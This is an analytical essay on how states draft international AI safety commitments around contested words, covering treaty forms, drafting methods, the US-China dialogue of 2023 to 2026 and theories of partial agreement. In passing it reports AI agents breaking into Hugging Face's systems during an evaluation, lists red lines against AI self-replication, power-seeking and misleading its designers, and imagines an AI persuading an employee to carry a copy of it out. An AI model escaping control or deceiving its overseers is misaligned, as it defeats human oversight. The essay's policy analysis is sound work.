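# Drafting international AI safety commitments when states dispute the words

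## Contested words in AI agreements and how negotiators handle them

In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement on artificial intelligence that dozens of other governments adopted at a summit in Paris (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). Both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

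The two meetings belong to a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved to Seoul in May 2024. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the emphasis shifted from safety to adoption and investment. Each summit produced international texts containing commitments, meaning legal or political undertakings by states. Governments that want limits on dangerous AI often disagree less about the limits than about the words around them, such as "safety", "inclusive" and "human rights". These terms are contested because they both describe something and approve of it, so a government that accepts one concedes part of a dispute. A minister who signs up to "inclusive AI" also accepts that inclusion is a proper aim for an AI agreement, which some ministers dispute.

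### Kinds of text, and what each binds a state to

A treaty is the strongest kind of agreement, but a document's title does little to determine whether it is one. Under the criteria in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the text, and it must be in writing. Treaties often require ratification after signing. Until it ratifies, a government that has signed must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's own duties do not yet bind it.

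A declaration usually has what the Department of Justice Canada calls political or moral force, but no legal force. Drafters often choose the title "declaration" to signal this. Some declarations are treaties, however, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong, so a reader has to look for what the parties intended. Joint statements from summits are also usually non-binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which records the EU states' approval of the Paris text, classifies that text as "NBI", for non-binding instrument.

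A UN resolution's legal force depends on the body that adopts it. According to UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to member states, except those on the UN's own budget and administration. The Security Council can bind states when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace.

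The weakest kind is the readout, one government's published account of a meeting. It binds nobody, and the other government's account may differ. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, China published first. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese readout, in which Xi insisted on human control of AI and Trump favoured more dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House then announced that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry says it respects the new term and "attaches importance" to it, which falls short of agreeing to use it. Both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. Where there are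 only readouts, an outsider can treat little more than the overlap between them as agreed.

Diplomats fight over words even in texts that bind no one. One reason is that the words can later become binding. The UN did not originally intend the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to be binding, but the UN Treaty Collection cites it as a declaration whose provisions may later have become binding as custom. The other reason is how negotiators write the next text.

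### How a text gets its words

The United Nations procedure is the best documented, and other forums borrow from it. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* describes how a chair takes delegations through a draft passage by passage. If nobody proposes a change, the passage is provisionally agreed. If delegations cannot settle a change in reasonable time, they put the disputed words in square brackets, with a slash between alternatives, and move on. A line from an AI text at this stage might read: "AI that is safe[, inclusive] and [ethical / trustworthy]". The second reading covers only the bracketed words. Some of these disputes have been resolved by then, because a delegation has seen the rest of the text and is no longer worried, has checked with its capital, or has made a deal outside the meeting. A strong convention discourages reopening agreed passages. Still, no delegation's consent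 is final until it can see the whole text, so it can concede one word in exchange for another much later in the draft.

The brackets exist because of the consensus rule, under which a text passes only if no participating state objects. According to the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2023), the same rule applies to single amendments, so one delegation's objection keeps an amendment out. That gives each delegation something close to a veto over each word. In the General Assembly, a sponsor who fails to get consensus can still ask for a vote. A summit host can publish the text and let governments decide whether to sign, as France did in Paris. A state that objects at a summit therefore withholds only its own signature, whereas under a strict consensus rule it can block the text for everyone.

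Negotiators settle most disputes over wording before any minister arrives. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text that went to EU delegations on 10 February, nine days before the date in the declaration. The final version differs from this draft in little more than spelling, grammar and the blanks for endorsers' names.

Drafters also usually reuse agreed language, wording that states accepted in an earlier text, to avoid reopening the dispute. In its editing advice to delegations, the United Nations (2018) recommends basing a new resolution on the final adopted version of the last one, for accuracy and speed. The political effect is probably larger than these practical benefits, because a delegation that accepted a phrase last year has to explain why it objects now. When states dispute a word in a non-binding declaration,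 they are therefore also disputing the starting point for later declarations.

A government that accepts a text but objects to one of its words has a few options. With a treaty, it can make a reservation, which excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state alone, if the treaty permits reservations and this one does not defeat the treaty's purpose. It can instead attach an interpretative declaration, which only records how it interprets the text. Under rule 88 of the General Assembly, the president may let members explain their votes before or after voting. Political statements have no formal equivalent, so governments improvise. When the EU states approved the Paris text, Italy voted in favour but stated in the minutes that it had too few details about one of the initiatives, a public-interest AI platform, and would decide later whether to join it.

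Under the UN's drafting advice, a resolution's preamble, which sets out its background, can be somewhat imprecise, but the operative paragraphs, where states decide to do something, should be precise. The preamble is therefore also a suitable place for a word that nobody wants to define.

### What makes a word contested

The usual account of contested words comes from the British philosopher W. B. Gallie in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie wanted to know why people keep arguing about "art" or "democracy" even after they notice that they use the words differently, which should end the argument if it were only a misunderstanding.

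Gallie's model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referees. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for spin. Each team's supporters sincerely call their own side "the champions" because they think it plays the game best, and there is no score to prove them wrong. Gallie thinks people dispute the word "democracy" in the same way. It can mean chiefly that a majority can remove its government, that every citizen has an equal chance of office, or that people take a continuous part in running their affairs. All three are part of democracy, but people disagree over which matters most.

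He set seven conditions. Four concern what the word is used to praise: it must be an achievement that people value, it must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity, and what counts as the achievement must be able to change with unpredictable circumstances. The fifth is that each party knows others contest its use of the word and has some grasp of their criteria, so it uses the word "both aggressively and defensively". The last two separate a contested concept from a muddled one. All the users must trace the word to an original exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be at least plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves that exemplar's achievement.

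Gallie admitted that none of his own examples fitted his seven conditions perfectly, and the vocabulary of AI agreements fits them unevenly too. "Human rights" fits fairly well, because governments that rank civil liberties first and governments that rank economic development first can both point to the 1948 declaration. "Human-centric" fits badly, because it has no obvious exemplar and may just be two ideas sharing a label. A definitions clause might clear up that kind of confusion, but when a word is properly contested, each side will take the definition as another attempt to win. Words that don't meet all seven conditions can still hold up a negotiation, so "contested term" here covers them too.

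### The main terms

Even "safety" is contested. Its supporters use it to mean preventing harm, whether from a faulty product or a system that escapes its operators. In Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance objected that protecting a child from an online predator is different from keeping an adult from an opinion that officials regard as misinformation. People who share his concern see "safety" as a way to introduce censorship. "Security" suits them better because it brings to mind attackers and hostile states. CSIS noted that Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. Critics of the change associate "security" with protecting the state while overlooking harm to individuals, and think officials can cite it when they want to withhold information.

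"Trustworthy" is less disputed. It stays in so many drafts probably because a company can read it as meaning only that its product works. Opponents of regulation still have some reason to be wary of the word, since trustworthiness is one of the ideas behind the EU's AI Act, and Emmanuel Macron argued in Paris that without regulation people would reject AI as unreliable.

Developing countries read "inclusive" as a claim to computing power, skills and a say in decisions. The UN Secretary-General warned in a speech of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". The US government was reportedly unhappy with the references to inclusivity and diversity in the Paris statement. In American politics, those words are tied to a domestic dispute over diversity programmes that has little to do with poorer countries' access to AI.

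Everyone opposes "bias", but they mean different things by it. Advocates of fairness mean systems that treat people worse because of their race or sex. Vance meant political slant when he demanded AI free from "ideological bias". Some of the corrections that fairness advocates want are what Vance's side calls bias, so every state could sign a clause against bias and still disagree about what it requires.

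The dispute over "gender" is much older than AI. Supporters of the word take it to mean equality between women and men and protection for people whom biased systems harm, while objectors associate it with a theory that gender is separable from biological sex. At the UN's 1995 conference on women in Beijing, the Holy See stated for the record that it understood the word as grounded in biological sex. The Paris statement refers to gender equality, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists the Vatican among its signatories.

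To its supporters, "human rights" means a limit on what a government may do to a person with AI, especially through surveillance. Governments that object to the term see it as outsiders claiming a right to judge their domestic order. Because "human-centric" is vaguer, it avoids much of this dispute. The EU uses it, and Xi called in Washington for a "people-centred" approach. A European official would normally have the individual in mind, while in Chinese official usage "the people" is more naturally a collective for which the state speaks. Each may suspect the other of using a good word for a bad purpose. Journalists also use "human-centric" loosely. Fortune (2026) described the New Delhi declaration as built on inclusive, human-centric principles, though neither "inclusive" nor "human-centric" appears in it.

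"Sustainable" can refer to the electricity and water that AI uses, but also to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which broadly cover poverty, health and equality. The United States reportedly also objected to environmental references in the Paris statement. "Sovereignty," by contrast, appeals to governments that want fewer outside rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Smaller countries also like the word because it can mean not depending on foreign companies. Critics see it as an excuse for keeping inspectors out.

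### Three ways to redraft a clause

Take an invented clause:

> Each party shall ensure that advanced AI systems are safe, inclusive and consistent with human rights.

If one government will not accept "inclusive" and another will not accept "human rights", negotiators can leave the clause as it is and keep bargaining, on the view that safety and ethics belong together. Those who want to move on have three methods.

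Deliberate ambiguity means choosing wording that parties who disagree can each accept on their own reading:

> Each party shall take appropriate measures to ensure that advanced AI systems are trustworthy and benefit all.

One government reads "benefit all" as inclusion and another as economic growth, and each decides for itself what is "appropriate". Deliberately vague wording is a recognised drafting practice. The United Nations tells delegations that its editors know about "constructive ambiguity" and will help preserve the intended vagueness in all six official languages.

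Separate tracks means dividing the subject among different texts or forums, so that a dispute in one need not block another:

> Agreement A: Each party shall ensure that advanced AI systems are safe.
>
> Agreement B: Each party shall ensure that advanced AI systems are inclusive and consistent with human rights.

States that want stronger commitments can use an optional protocol, an established treaty form that states usually adopt on the same day as the main treaty but ratify separately. The protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and the rest stay with the main treaty. Agreement A still contains the word "safe", so any problems the word causes remain.

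Narrow technical scope means limiting the commitment to named dangers, events or actions and leaving out the reasons for it:

> Each party shall notify the others within 24 hours of learning that an AI system in its territory has copied itself to computers outside its operator's control.

The clause no longer contains any words of praise. It has a trigger, the event or measured level at which a duty begins to apply, and the parties could still argue over what counts as a copy, or as learning of one. But a government can sign it without conceding anything about what AI is for. Both this draft and Agreement A are cases of decoupling, which means agreement on AI safety in a text that contains no wider ethics language (wording on rights, fairness, inclusion, gender, sustainability and the like). Separate tracks put that language in its own text, while narrow scope leaves it out altogether.

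### Three survival tests

A redraft that ends an argument in the conference room may still be worth little. Three tests help to tell.

The first is whether the needed states adopt the text. Which states are needed depends on the danger. For a commitment about the most capable AI models, ninety signatures without the United States or China would not be enough, because companies in those two countries build most of these models.

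The second is whether the states that adopted the text apply it the same way in a real case. If a model copies itself out of a laboratory, two governments reading the same clause should agree on whether a duty has begun and what it requires. If one thinks "appropriate measures" requires only a phone call and the other thinks it requires a shutdown, the text has failed, even if many governments signed it.

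The third is whether the text outlasts a change of government. A new administration can withdraw from a commitment, or remain a signatory but stop acting on it, and it has more reason to do either when the wording reflects its predecessor's politics. The American administration that declined to sign the Paris statement had been in office for three weeks.

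## The case for limiting commitments to named technical dangers

The case for limiting commitments to named technical dangers is that rival governments can fear the same dangers without trusting each other or sharing any values. Two governments that disagree about almost everything AI is for can still both fear a system that neither can switch off. Several of the clearest advocates of this approach are Chinese scholars writing about the United States. In September 2026, Washington proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said such a system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". The two sides only have to admit that they are vulnerable to the same things. A commentator named Teng wrote in China Daily, "Cooperation is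 not a concession; it is responsible self-protection." Teng cited the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risk while competing fiercely.

Another Tsinghua scholar, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic". She recommends "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* takes as its model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. It concludes that the two countries can keep a dialogue on risk going when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both governments see some value in it. But China called off the maritime talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives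 visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

The fears are fairly specific. Analysts at CISS, Tsinghua's centre for international security, warn that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that AI could give small groups biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that uncontrolled AI was a threat that "none of its members would choose" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

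Domestic law offers some evidence that governments share these fears. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* compares rules that American and Chinese lawmakers wrote separately. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including losses of control and thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. New York gives companies about 72 hours to report. China also requires rapid reports of serious incidents. Officials in both countries will therefore be collecting similar information, though it is unclear whether they would share it with each other. The two American laws are also state laws, not federal ones.

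### What rivals can safely do together

Rivals that share a fear still have reasons not to work on it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks to a government of cooperating on technical safety research. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets, since a joint study of AI cyberattacks could require each country to describe its own digital infrastructure. A rival could also plant a backdoor in a shared tool. Governments have sometimes decided that the benefit was worth the risk. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. These early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

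The researchers then judged four areas of work against these risks and found two easier to share. The first is verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Checking a claim seldom makes a system more capable, and the parties can agree beforehand on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, states let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The second is protocols, or written procedures for developing and handling AI. The parties mostly write down what they all know, so they reveal little.

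Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations were judged harder. Computers that run safety experiments can also train harmful systems. To find out the worst a model can do, testers need techniques for drawing out its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models.

These are the judgements of 22 researchers and are not based on measurements. They also concern research, which commits a government to less than a treaty does. One proposal does apply to treaty drafting. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments agree on a common definition of an "AI incident". Governments would then have to decide how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it, what the report contains and who receives it. The researchers also warn that protocols may become more political than the other areas, because states and companies tend to use standard-setting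 to advance their own interests.

### The scientists' red lines

Scientists from both countries have already drafted limits of this kind. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Western and Chinese researchers, among them Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award. In Beijing in March 2024 they signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five things that no AI system should do:

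- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to "unduly" increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

At its next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, IDAIS asked states to "carve out AI safety" as a field for joint academic and technical work, separate from the competition over capabilities. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that show a model is near a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards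 and verification, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

The organisers report that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the Beijing list. But no government has signed it, and the people who did sign already shared the worry, so their agreement is weak evidence of what states would accept. The scientists left ethics language out of the five red lines, but their statements as a whole are broader. The Beijing text asks for institutions that govern advanced AI "safely and inclusively" and share its benefits broadly, and the Venice text calls for "ethical norms for AI engineering".

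### Building a clause

A drafter turns a red line into a commitment by naming the danger, setting the trigger, stating the duty and leaving out the reasons. A useful test case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the break-in, and its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own.

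That definition names a danger without any words of praise, but it would make a poor trigger. A company can always insist that it is about to regain control, and officials could argue for weeks over "reliably". A trigger works better if it is an event with a date and a time. An invented clause might read:

> If an AI system operated from one party's territory enters computers belonging to someone else without permission, that party shall notify the other party's contact point within 24 hours of learning of the entry. The notice shall state when the entry began, which networks the system reached and whether the system is still running.

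The duty covers only facts the operator can look up. The clause gives no reason for the duty, so an American official can defend it at home as protection against cyberattacks, and a Chinese official can defend it as a way of keeping technology under control. The July break-in would have started the 24-hour period under either justification.

Supporters of narrow scope less often mention that leaving out the reasons for a commitment makes it harder to apply to cases the drafters did not foresee. Suppose a clause covers only AI systems that enter other people's computers. It would not apply if a system persuaded an employee to carry a copy of it out of the building, although the parties would surely have wanted it to. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters read a treaty in the light of its object and purpose, which they often look for in the preamble. If the drafters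 stated no purpose, interpreters have less to guide them. Technical wording also does not settle where the line should be. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, favours verifiable limits but thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology.

### The precedent of hijacking and bombing

Governments have built agreements this way on terrorism, a word at least as contested as "safety". In 1937 the League of Nations adopted a convention with a general definition of terrorism, but only one state ratified it and it never entered into force. After the Second World War, governments made separate agreements on specific acts.

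The 1970 Hague Convention on the seizure of aircraft has nearly all the parts of a narrow clause. The danger is that someone on board takes control of an aircraft by force or threat. The trigger is that the aircraft is "in flight", defined as the time from when all the external doors close after boarding until one opens for passengers to get off. The duty falls on any state that finds the hijacker in its territory, which must either extradite the person or submit the case to its prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". The convention's stated reasons concern passenger safety and public confidence in flying. It does not use the word "terrorism" or make the offence depend on the hijacker's cause. More than 180 states have joined, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran.

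Later conventions deal with attacks on diplomats, hostage-taking, bombings and other acts in much the same way. India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, but the UN has still not adopted one. Governments cannot agree whether a definition of terrorism should cover armed movements fighting foreign occupation, or how it should treat the armed forces of states.

Listing acts did not end this dispute. When Pakistan joined the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, it declared that the convention did not apply to armed struggles for self-determination against foreign occupation, and several governments objected. The same disagreement blocks the comprehensive convention, but here it concerned one state's position, and the convention remained in force for the others. This is probably the most encouraging part of the precedent for AI negotiators.

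The Hague Convention is an imperfect comparison because it obliges governments to act against hijackers, whom few officials want to protect. An AI incident clause would oblige a government to report on its own leading companies, and possibly its own armed forces, to its main rival. A list of acts can also become outdated. Hijackers flew airliners into buildings in September 2001, but governments did not expressly make it an offence to use a civil aircraft as a weapon until the Beijing Convention of 2010.

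### The American and Chinese record, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have tried the narrow approach with each other several times. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open talks on AI, according to Fudan University, and officials met in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

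In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published by Asia Society before the September 2026 summit, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The commitment is very narrow, yet careful readers disagree about its scope. Bucknall and colleagues say it was also an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. That would be a much larger promise, because a state can leave the launch decision to a human and still use AI to detect incoming missiles. Analysts at CISS consider a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and want both countries to weigh AI's possible benefits.

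The Geneva channel ended after the change of government in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. That began to change in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. They did not formalise it then. In Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the analyst Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would use the first session to try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier AI model is.

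US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and announced that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed the alert system. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on the dialogue and on a channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the relevant passages from both governments, which are nearly the same except for the name of the technology.

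When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on the security risks of AI, according to the Chinese readout in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent described a more definite result in an American television interview the next day, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout does not mention any agreement on military decisions.

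| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel, September | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent) | the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xi) |

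The difference in names let each government publish in its own vocabulary. In the Shenzhen readout, Chinese editors used "super intelligence" when they paraphrased Trump and "AI" when they paraphrased Xi. But Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A future American official who wanted to avoid making a call could choose the researchers' meaning and argue that the channel did not cover an ordinary AI agent.

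The difference over human control is larger, because Bessent's version concerns the military and Xi's concerns AI as a whole. Bessent was also inconsistent about scope, referring first to "any" military decision, then to "major military actions" and to no "major military operation" starting without a human. Choosing the target of a single drone strike would fall under the first description but probably not the others. Xi's phrase is just as open to interpretation. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cites an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal that suggests a broad meaning of human control, including the preservation of human judgement and power. American safety researchers usually use the term to mean that people can correct a system or shut it down. Diplomats have argued for years over similar words in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

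The trigger for the incident channel is still unclear. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, but *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not explain what would count as an incident. By 10 November Bessent was referring to "serious" ones, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote of "AI-related incidents" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which could include human hackers using an AI tool. An official could not tell from any of these descriptions whether to use the channel.

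Bessent speaks for the American side, but neither government has publicly named a contact point to answer alerts or said what the receiving country should do after one. In September, Sun listed the missing parts as designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. In the 10 November speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could be a simple protocol, or it could run into the evaluation problem that Bucknall and colleagues identified, depending on how much detail the testers share. The reports from Shenzhen do not mention whether officials held the dialogue session due in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

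### Is it too narrow to matter?

Critics can take this record as evidence that rivals will agree only on commitments too narrow to matter. The Lima statement probably required neither country to give anything up, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system was easily achievable but that "little will change" in the competition itself. The arrangement also leaves out the companies that run the laboratories where incidents would start. Direct lines between the two countries have failed before. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Some officials may also like narrow talks because they do not lead to broader ones. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue and added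 that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The channel is meant for emergencies, not for slowing the AI race, so part of this criticism misses its purpose. It would be used if an AI system from one country damaged networks in the other and the victim had hours to decide whether it was under attack. A short factual message could then matter a great deal, provided the two governments already knew when to send it and to whom.

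The September texts name a channel and a subject but contain no trigger and no stated duty, so each government can define "incident" as it likes. In practice, this fault is closer to deliberate ambiguity than to narrow technical scope. The wording has passed the first survival test, since the two states that matter most adopted it, but nobody can yet say whether they would apply it alike.

The critics also conflate how much a commitment covers with how much it demands. The Hague Convention covers one crime and demands a great deal. A ban on AI systems that can copy themselves without human approval would be as narrow as the duty to report a break-in, but it would cost companies in both countries far more. So far, Washington and Beijing have announced narrow commitments only where the demands were light. The critics therefore have a fair point about these two governments, but a weaker one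 about limiting commitments to named dangers.

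## The case for shared words with unsettled meanings

Supporters of deliberate ambiguity hope that governments that could never agree on a definition of "trustworthy" will still sign a text that uses the word, and will act a little better because they signed. The theory that seems to support this hope comes from American constitutional law, and it fits less well than it first appears.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people settle legal disputes while still disagreeing about philosophy. They agree on a result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. Two judges might both rule that a city must let a peaceful march go ahead, one because free speech serves democracy and the other because officials should not choose who may speak. Both can sign a judgment that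 covers only the march. Sunstein thinks this habit keeps a diverse society stable and lets its members show each other respect.

The 24-hour duty to report an AI break-in would be the kind of agreement Sunstein described in 1995, since Washington and Beijing could each accept it for their own reasons. His argument therefore supports keeping commitments narrow and technical more directly than it supports wording them vaguely.

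### Agreeing on a practice and agreeing on a word

Suppose two governments both shut down AI systems that copy themselves without permission, one because it fears criminals and the other because it fears public disorder. An outsider can check whether each has done it. Now suppose both sign a sentence requiring AI to respect privacy. One bans facial recognition by the police, the other installs it in every railway station, and both report that they are complying. They share a word but act differently, whereas Sunstein defended agreements like the first, in which the parties act alike for different reasons.

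Sunstein (2007) later made some room for shared words. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* called agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech and equality under the law, crucial to making a constitution. People can evidently found a state on phrases they understand differently. But he thought life under an existing constitution depends on agreement about particular doctrines and practices, which courts and legislatures work out over many years. Summit declarations also use abstract phrases, but they usually have no courts to work out the particulars.

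### The theory in AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy, though for researchers rather than states. They worried about a split between scholars who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and scholars who study the dangers of much more capable systems. They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both camps could support limits on opaque tools that shape what people believe and do, one out of concern about companies that profit from surveillance and the other out of concern that a future generation could use AI to lock in its own values indefinitely.

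Stix and Maas are strict about what the parties must agree on. They give a certification scheme for AI products with named safety tests as an example of a good agreement, and "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" as an example of a bad one, though most summits would easily adopt it. They call the bad outcome a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because the parties become less able to discuss their differences openly and get no usable policy in return.

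They also warn that even a good agreement may be brittle. Since nobody has examined the underlying dispute, nobody knows which future question will reopen it. This probably matters more for states than for researchers, because researchers who fall out can go back to writing separate papers, while governments may accuse each other of breaking a promise.

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues argue that countries can cooperate on AI without agreeing on principles. The paper draws on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. Some subjects don't need a common standard. On others, people can accept the same practical rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". The paper's example is human rights. Buddhism gives the human agent a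 much less special place in the cosmos than most Western philosophy does, yet both traditions seem able to justify the same rights.

Another of their examples is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states could not have concluded if they had first needed to agree on ethics. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. This weakens the example, because the treaty fails the first survival test, adoption by the states that matter.

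The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected that norms which everyone can justify in their own way risk becoming too "thin" to require anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm is more robust when several traditions each have good reasons for it. That seems right for a ban on torture, where the traditions support the same ban. It works less well for a word with no agreed meaning, such as "fairness", because if each government decides for itself what the word requires, the traditions may be supporting different norms.

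Part of their argument counts against leaving words open. They think misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East and West than people suppose. For example, Western commentators often assume that China cares little about data privacy, but in November 2019 Chinese authorities banned 100 apps for failing to meet privacy standards. If two delegations leave "privacy" undefined because they expect to disagree, they may never find out how much of a definition they could have agreed on.

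The best argument for leaving a word undefined is that any definition originates in a particular place and may carry that place's assumptions. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), participants in a study of AI ethics said that widely adopted frameworks often fail in other countries because they assume particular cultural ideas of harm and fairness. The researchers conclude that such frameworks can override local legal and cultural systems. The study is evidence of what its participants think and did not test any agreement between states. But it helps explain why a delegation might rather leave "fairness" undefined than accept a definition that officials in Brussels or Washington wrote for everyone.

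### Five ways to leave a meaning open

A text can leave a disputed noun undefined. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for AI to respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights". ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that Western documents use much the same nouns, but that countries may interpret them differently and rank the values differently when they conflict. The undefined noun can also be the name for the text itself, as in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where governments have had a mandate to draft elements of an "instrument" without prejudging what kind.

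A qualifier such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible" leaves a duty in place and lets each party decide how much of it to perform, or when. The Beijing principles call for AI to be "as fair as possible". In December 1948, the UN General Assembly resolved that Palestinian refugees who wished to go home should be able to do so "at the earliest practicable date", but did not say who would decide when that date had come. Nineteen years later, Syria's representative, George Tomeh, complained that the Assembly had recalled the refugees' right at eighteen regular sessions, and he asked what had happened to it, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967).

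Drafters can give each side a phrase and leave the conflict between the phrases unresolved. China's 2019 national AI governance principles call for both "full respect for each country's principles and practices" and a broad consensus on international standards and norms. A government that wants to be left alone and one that wants common rules can each quote the document in support.

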